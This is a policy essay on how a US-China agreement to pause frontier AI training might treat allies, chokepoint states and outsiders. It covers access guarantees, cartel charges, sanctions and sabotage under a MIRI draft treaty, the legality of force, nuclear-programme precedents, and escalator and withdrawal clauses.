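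The U.S. cut in access to Anthropic's AI did not exempt allies. The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) lists Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan among the countries affected, and reports that French and German intelligence agencies now work with European companies. The European Commission said that measures against AI risks should not discriminate against partners. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). She added that the episode showed the need for technological sovereignty.

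Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that access began to return on 1 July. The interruption was short, and the government may have had evidence it did not share. But the interruption undermined the kind of offer an AI agreement would depend on. A health service that relied on supervised American compute could lose it just as quickly, even if its government had kept every promise.

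The parties could make the offer more credible by placing the chips in the recipient's own territory, under inspection, and by writing access into the treaty instead of leaving it to national licences. Chips there would be harder to withdraw than remote access to a model, which can be switched off in hours, because removing thousands of chips from another country requires its consent or force. A committee like the Multilateral Fund's could decide whether to suspend access. Washington and Beijing would give up some control with each of these steps, and chips abroad would be harder to recover if a member broke the rules.

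*How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, an essay from the research group Forethought, considers a more drastic guarantee. Middle powers would keep supplying the United States with chips in return for access to frontier AI, and would be able to destroy American data centres if the United States withdrew that access. The United States would be very unlikely to agree, but the proposal shows that a written promise might offer little protection once one side had a decisive lead.

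### The charge that the deal is a cartel

A US-China pause could look very much like a cartel, in which rival producers agree to limit output and keep others out of the market. Under the MIRI draft, nobody could train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP, but countries would keep the models they already had. Mistral used about 20 times that amount to train Large 4. It could keep selling the model but could not train a successor with as much compute, while American and Chinese companies could keep selling much stronger models. The date of the freeze would divide countries by what they already had, much as the 1967 cut-off in the Non-Proliferation Treaty did.

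India refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty partly because it divides states into those allowed nuclear weapons and those forbidden them, a division that Jaswant Singh, later India's foreign minister, called "nuclear apartheid" in 1998. On AI, Prime Minister Narendra Modi told the Paris summit in February 2025 that governance also means "ensuring access to all, especially in the Global South". The African Union's AI strategy, adopted in 2024, treats AI mainly as a means of development and calls for investment in infrastructure, data and skills. In July 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for "locked-in access" for developing countries, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. He was speaking at the first international AI forum to bring together all 193 UN members.

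These are requests for access and capacity, which supervised compute would partly meet. A pause would rule out what European governments are asking for, and France's finance minister has already dismissed American calls for a slowdown as self-serving. The parties could answer that the limit would also apply to their own future models, and that their companies would give up the most valuable projects. That answer would be more convincing if they also shared their existing models on equal terms.

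Washington and Beijing now compete for the support of third states, which gives those states some bargaining power. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) argues that American policy offers allies few rewards and treats the rest of the world as a market. By contrast, Carnegie Endowment's *The Other AI Race* (2025) reports that Xi has told Chinese officials to help countries in the Global South improve their technological capabilities. The Forethought essay advises middle powers to turn to China if the United States does not give them enough access for their security. A joint agreement between the two powers would remove that option, making their penalties more effective and the charge that they are a cartel more convincing.

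### A seat for the states that hold chokepoints

The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan have better bargaining positions than most states, since the parties need their help to deny chips to anyone else. Winter-Levy and colleagues think such leverage would be valuable in almost every future they considered. Under the MIRI draft, these states would give up sales and would also help police the agreement, but the United States and China would be the first members of its Executive Council. The four would have good reason to ask for seats before agreeing to anything.

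Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* gives an example of what other states might get for joining an agreement. It proposes a joint project to build AI with human-level general abilities, modelled on Intelsat, the organisation countries set up in 1964 to run communications satellites together. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany included for their roles in the chip supply chain. Members would invest in the project, receive a share of its returns and ban frontier training outside it. The project would not be a pause, and it leaves out China and Taiwan. A pause agreement could also offer founding seats, but it would have fewer profits to share.

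These states could also threaten to build their own models. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* argues that European countries and others besides the two leaders could probably produce frontier models within a few years by pooling their computing power, though they would need much more investment to keep up as the frontier advanced. It adds that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. During a pause the frontier would stop advancing, which would make the threat more believable. These states could therefore get better terms by waiting to join, unless the founders limited their best offer to states that joined before the pause began.

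Giving more states seats on the Council would slow it down, because every new member would gain a veto over sales of chipmaking equipment. South Korea might use its veto to keep a competitor from equipping a factory, and the Netherlands might approve only sales that suited ASML. The parties could reduce this problem by giving supplier states a vote on export rules but no veto over individual sales. If the Netherlands had no vote, its government would have to explain to parliament why Washington and Beijing were deciding what ASML could sell.

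## What could the parties do if an outsider pressed on?

If an outsider refused every offer and kept approaching the frozen frontier, the parties could coerce it, raise their own limits to stay ahead, or end the agreement. Force has delayed some nuclear programmes by perhaps a year or two, and it would be hardest to use against France, the most likely outsider. A small joint increase in the limits would usually be less dangerous than force and do less damage than ending the agreement, but the parties could not fully undo it.

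### The MIRI draft's graded measures

Under Article XI of the MIRI draft, a party that suspects another of cheating starts by making a complaint. The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. If the explanation doesn't resolve the concern, the Executive Council can help settle the matter. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions" under Article XII.

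A non-party gets no such hearing, but Article XII still applies to it. Parties would normally begin with trade restrictions, limits on its assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those failed, or in an emergency, a party could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize chips or destroy hardware by military force. It would need credible evidence that the target was building superintelligence or about to start, and its response would have to be necessary and proportionate.

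The acting state would have to publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it would stop. It could not annex territory or use the action to change a government. The other parties would promise not to retaliate. But any party could act alone, and the Executive Council would review the action only afterwards. If the Council decided by consensus, as it does on surprise inspections, the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

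The draft also leaves unclear what would justify an attack, even though Scher and colleagues spell out the threat because they think deterrence works better when everyone knows the consequences. Article XII covers work "aimed at developing or deploying ASI" (artificial superintelligence) in violation of the draft's limits. Mistral trained Large 4 with about 20 times the permitted compute, yet the model is far from superintelligence. Counting every run above the limit would let the parties threaten France over a fairly harmless model, but if only the last steps towards superintelligence counted, the evidence might come too late.

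### Whether force would be legal

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against one another. The Charter makes exceptions for self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", under Article 51, and for force that the Security Council authorises under Chapter VII. The MIRI draft cites Article 51 and argues that the speed of the danger may require pre-emptive action, but governments that accept self-defence before an attack generally limit it to imminent attacks, and training a model is not an attack, however dangerous the result might be.

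The parties could not make strikes on an outsider lawful by agreeing to them. Their promise to tolerate one another's strikes would not bind the outsider, and Article 103 of the UN Charter puts Charter duties above conflicting duties in any other treaty. They could refuse to sell the outsider chips without raising this legal problem.

A Security Council resolution would give the parties a much stronger legal basis for acting. It needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. If the United States and China agreed, they could probably get sanctions against a country with no protector on the Council, but France could veto any measure against itself. The United States and China could also veto any resolution condemning their own strikes.

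### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed that states deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the attempt, an arrangement it called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The threats would escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to physical strikes and wider hostilities. The proposal mainly concerns the United States and China, but they could make the same threats to an outsider.

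Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that neither power could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Mazarr also sees no obvious point at which to attack, so each side would watch the other in constant fear of missing it. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that sabotage mostly causes delay, because developers can restart from a saved copy of the model. A state that expected to gain world dominance might accept the delay, and the deterring side would then have to threaten something worse.

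Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a race to superintelligence creates these dangers with or without their proposal. They also argue that deterrence does not need exact red lines. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where that line is. A threat that did not stop a project might still push it towards less risky methods.

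Some of these objections are weaker when the target is a third state. France has a few large clusters rather than hundreds, and a limit on training compute gives the parties an earlier warning than the arrival of superintelligence would. But France has nuclear weapons and belongs to NATO, so a threat to bomb a French data centre would hardly be credible. Threats to withdraw chip licences from Saudi Arabia or the Emirates would be much more credible.

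Sabotage might also become harder over time. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that security at AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals but weak enough for rival states to watch and sabotage the work. An outsider that expected sabotage would have good reason to improve its security. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain, which it calls dangerously unstable.

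Mazarr would instead have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and would invest in protecting society from AI-enabled attacks. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience. Resilience might let the parties live with an outsider whose AI was somewhat better than theirs, but it would help little against the danger MIRI fears most, a superintelligence that nobody controls.

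### What coercion achieved against nuclear programmes

The closest precedent for two leading powers acting against a third comes from July 1963. During the test-ban talks in Moscow, President Kennedy told his envoy, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would help to stop China's nuclear programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb a month later. In 1969, with Moscow and Beijing close to war, a Soviet diplomat asked how Washington would react to a Soviet attack on China's nuclear sites. This time the Americans gave no encouragement, so the two powers had never both wanted to act at the same time.

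Israel attacked Iraq's French-built reactor in June 1981, before it began operating. The Security Council unanimously condemned the strike. The strike ended any early chance of making plutonium there, but researchers disagree about how much it delayed Iraq's progress towards a weapon, because inspectors and French technicians would have made the reactor hard to misuse. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied the Iraqi programme, concluded that the attack led Saddam Hussein to commit to a secret and much larger weapons effort. That effort employed thousands of people by the time the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended it. Scher and colleagues cite those inspections as a precedent but leave out the 1981 strike, which is much closer to the pre-emptive action they propose.

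Attacks do not always lead to a larger programme. Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Syria is not known to have built another.

Iran has faced the longest campaign. In 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, reportedly an American and Israeli weapon, destroyed centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. MIRI says the worm probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Estimates of the delay it caused to Iran's program ranged from a few months to two years. Iran replaced the machines and had about twice as many installed by the end of 2013. A deal in 2015 limited its enrichment, but the United States left the deal in 2018.

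Pressure also made Iran speed up enrichment. After Western governments won a resolution against it at the IAEA in November 2024, Iran announced that it would quadruple its monthly output of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*. Weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90 per cent.

In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. The Pentagon estimated that this delayed Iran's nuclear programme by one to two years, while an early American intelligence assessment had estimated only months. Iran then suspended cooperation with inspectors, who can no longer confirm where its highly enriched uranium is. CFJC Today's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended all uranium enrichment* gives the stockpile as 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as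 60 per cent, which the head of the IAEA said could be enough for ten bombs.

A second war began on 28 February 2026, and attacks hit nuclear sites again (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). After three months of fighting, the IAEA had not significantly changed its assessment of the programme (The Algemeiner, *First IAEA Report on Iran's Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change Despite War*, 2026). That is partly because the agency can see so little. By November its inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites, and Iran had not let them into an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it had declared the year before (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). The strikes badly damaged Iran's known plants, but they also left other governments knowing much less about what remained.

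Iran is a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as Iraq was in 1981, so Iran's critics could accuse it of breaking its promises. The IAEA's board formally found Iran in breach just before the 2025 strikes. China and Russia still voted against a resolution that November urging Iran to comply, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. An outsider to an AI agreement would have broken no promise, so the United States and China might find it even harder to agree on punishing it.

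An attack on a data centre could delay the outsider for longer if it could not replace its chips. The outsider might rebuild the site within months, but new chips would have to get past the parties' export controls. Hiding the remaining chips would also slow the outsider. Ten secret sites with 1,000 H100s each, even if perfectly linked, would need 2.7 years for a training run that 100,000 chips could finish in 100 days. But copies of the model and knowledge of the methods would survive, and better methods would shorten the training time. The attack might also persuade a hesitant government to treat AI as a military programme. The MIRI Technical Governance Team concedes that parties unsure that they could stop a project might abandon the agreement and join the race.

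### An escalator clause for AI

An escalator clause would let the parties respond without attacking anyone or leaving the agreement. The MIRI draft has no such clause, although its technical body can change the compute limits.

| Element | Rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | An outsider is likely to match the frozen frontier within eight months |
| Evidence | Two independent kinds, accepted by experts from both parties |
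| Notice | Four months, during which the parties offer the outsider terms for joining |
| Increase | One jointly supervised training run with up to three times the compute of the best existing model |
| Way back | Permission expires after six months, and the parties cancel unfinished work if the outsider joins or stops |

The escalator clause of the 1936 naval treaty applied when an outsider's ship exceeded the treaty's limits. A similar rule for AI would apply from the first day, since Mistral has already exceeded the MIRI draft's limit. The trigger should therefore depend on how close an outsider is to the parties' best models. Four months' notice and a 100-day training run take a little over seven months, so a warning issued when the outsider is eight months behind would leave only about three weeks to spare.

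The evidence could come from private tests of the outsider's models, satellite images and power use, chip purchases, or whistleblowers. Public test scores would be weak evidence because they can make a model look closer to the frontier than it is. An outsider's refusal to open a suspicious site could count as one of the two kinds of evidence, but not both, since companies also have ordinary secrets to protect.

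Requiring two kinds of evidence greatly reduces false alarms, but it also means missing more threats. Suppose the parties review ten outsiders once a year for five years, and each review has a 3 per cent chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 78 per cent. If a false alarm requires two independent sources to be wrong at once, each with a 3 per cent chance of error, that falls to about 4 per cent. But if each source detects a real project 80 per cent of the time, both will detect it only 64 per cent of the time. These numbers are invented, and real sources would rarely be fully independent, but any rule strict enough to prevent false alarms would involve the same trade-off.

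The increase can be fairly small. If compute kept growing fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, as they have recently, tripling compute alone would equal about five months of progress. An outsider moving at half the leaders' old speed would need ten or eleven months to make the same progress. A single joint run would also keep each party from using the outsider as an excuse to get ahead of the other, which the naval powers may have done in 1936. The parties would need to agree beforehand on who could use the model.

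### Why a higher limit is hard to reverse

If the parties raise their compute limit and release a stronger model, outsiders can distil or copy it. The parties can restore the old limit afterwards, but the capability frontier will have advanced permanently. A navy, by contrast, can scrap an extra battleship, and its rivals can see that the ship has gone.

The clause should therefore forbid the parties from selling or publishing the new model. They could store it at a few guarded sites and delete it later. Even then, the researchers would remember which methods had worked, and a spy might already have copied the model. Any leak would help the outsider close the gap the parties had just opened. A ban on sales would at least give companies less reason to lobby for an increase.

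A false alarm could start the same process. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which American officials see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud service. The parties could misread a new data centre in Abu Dhabi in the same way. They would give notice, bring back their training teams and prepare chips, and the outsider might respond by starting the project they feared. If the parties then discovered their mistake, each would have to trust the other to stop again, and the stronger model might already exist.

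AI Frontiers also describes the opposite failure. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American policymakers in January 2025, although the United States had been watching Chinese AI closely. An outsider with fewer chips and better methods could arrive with just as little warning.

### Leaving or ending the agreement

The MIRI draft would make leaving very hard. It has no end date, and Article XV allows withdrawal only after extraordinary events, as the 1963 test ban did. The departing state would have to give up its large chip clusters during the 12 months' notice, and disable or hand over its advanced chipmaking equipment. If it later worked towards superintelligence, the remaining parties could still act against it under Article XII.

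These terms would be useless to a party that wanted to leave because an outsider was about to overtake it. If the United States gave notice for that reason, it would lose its chips before it was free to train. Scher and colleagues intended withdrawal to be unattractive because they want no state to be free to build superintelligence. They also mention switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters. Their draft therefore relies on coercion to deal with outsiders and gives a party little help if coercion fails.

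Finke starts from the opposite problem of how an agreement should loosen once its purpose has been met. He graded possible conditions for raising a compute limit. In the table, accuracy is how well a condition tracks the real risk, and sovereignty is how much freedom it leaves each state.

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition for loosening | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
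| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparing for AI's risks | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be set later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

Withdrawal after extraordinary events is the only condition that responds directly to an outsider, but it gets low grades for accuracy and verifiability because a state can call almost anything extraordinary. The other conditions could all leave the limit in place while a non-party exceeded it. The same is true of Scher and colleagues' conditions for lifting their proposed halt, such as a long record of success in making AI safe.

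Finke recommends a five-year agreement during which a new organisation proposes conditions for loosening it. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Either party could also withdraw on four months' notice, though Finke would omit this right if no outsider could reach the frontier. If MIRI's estimate of the catch-up time is right, the parties might have to decide whether to withdraw well before the first term ended.

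Four months' notice of withdrawal lets a leader respond to an outsider in time, but it also makes the agreement fragile. If Washington gave notice, Beijing would start preparing the same day, and the pause might end even if the warning about the outsider proved false. An escalator clause would let the parties make a limited response on the same timetable while inspections continued. A longer notice period for full withdrawal would then be less dangerous, because the parties would have another way to stay ahead of the outsider.

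The United States and China could also agree to end their restraint. Article 54 of the Vienna Convention lets the parties to a treaty end it at any time by unanimous consent. The MIRI draft requires even less, since its Executive Council can amend the agreement without the other members' approval. Amending it would be quick, but could leave South Korea or the Emirates with their chips under inspection while the United States and China resumed training. Governments that foresaw this might refuse to join unless the agreement also released them from their limits whenever those two countries raised their own.
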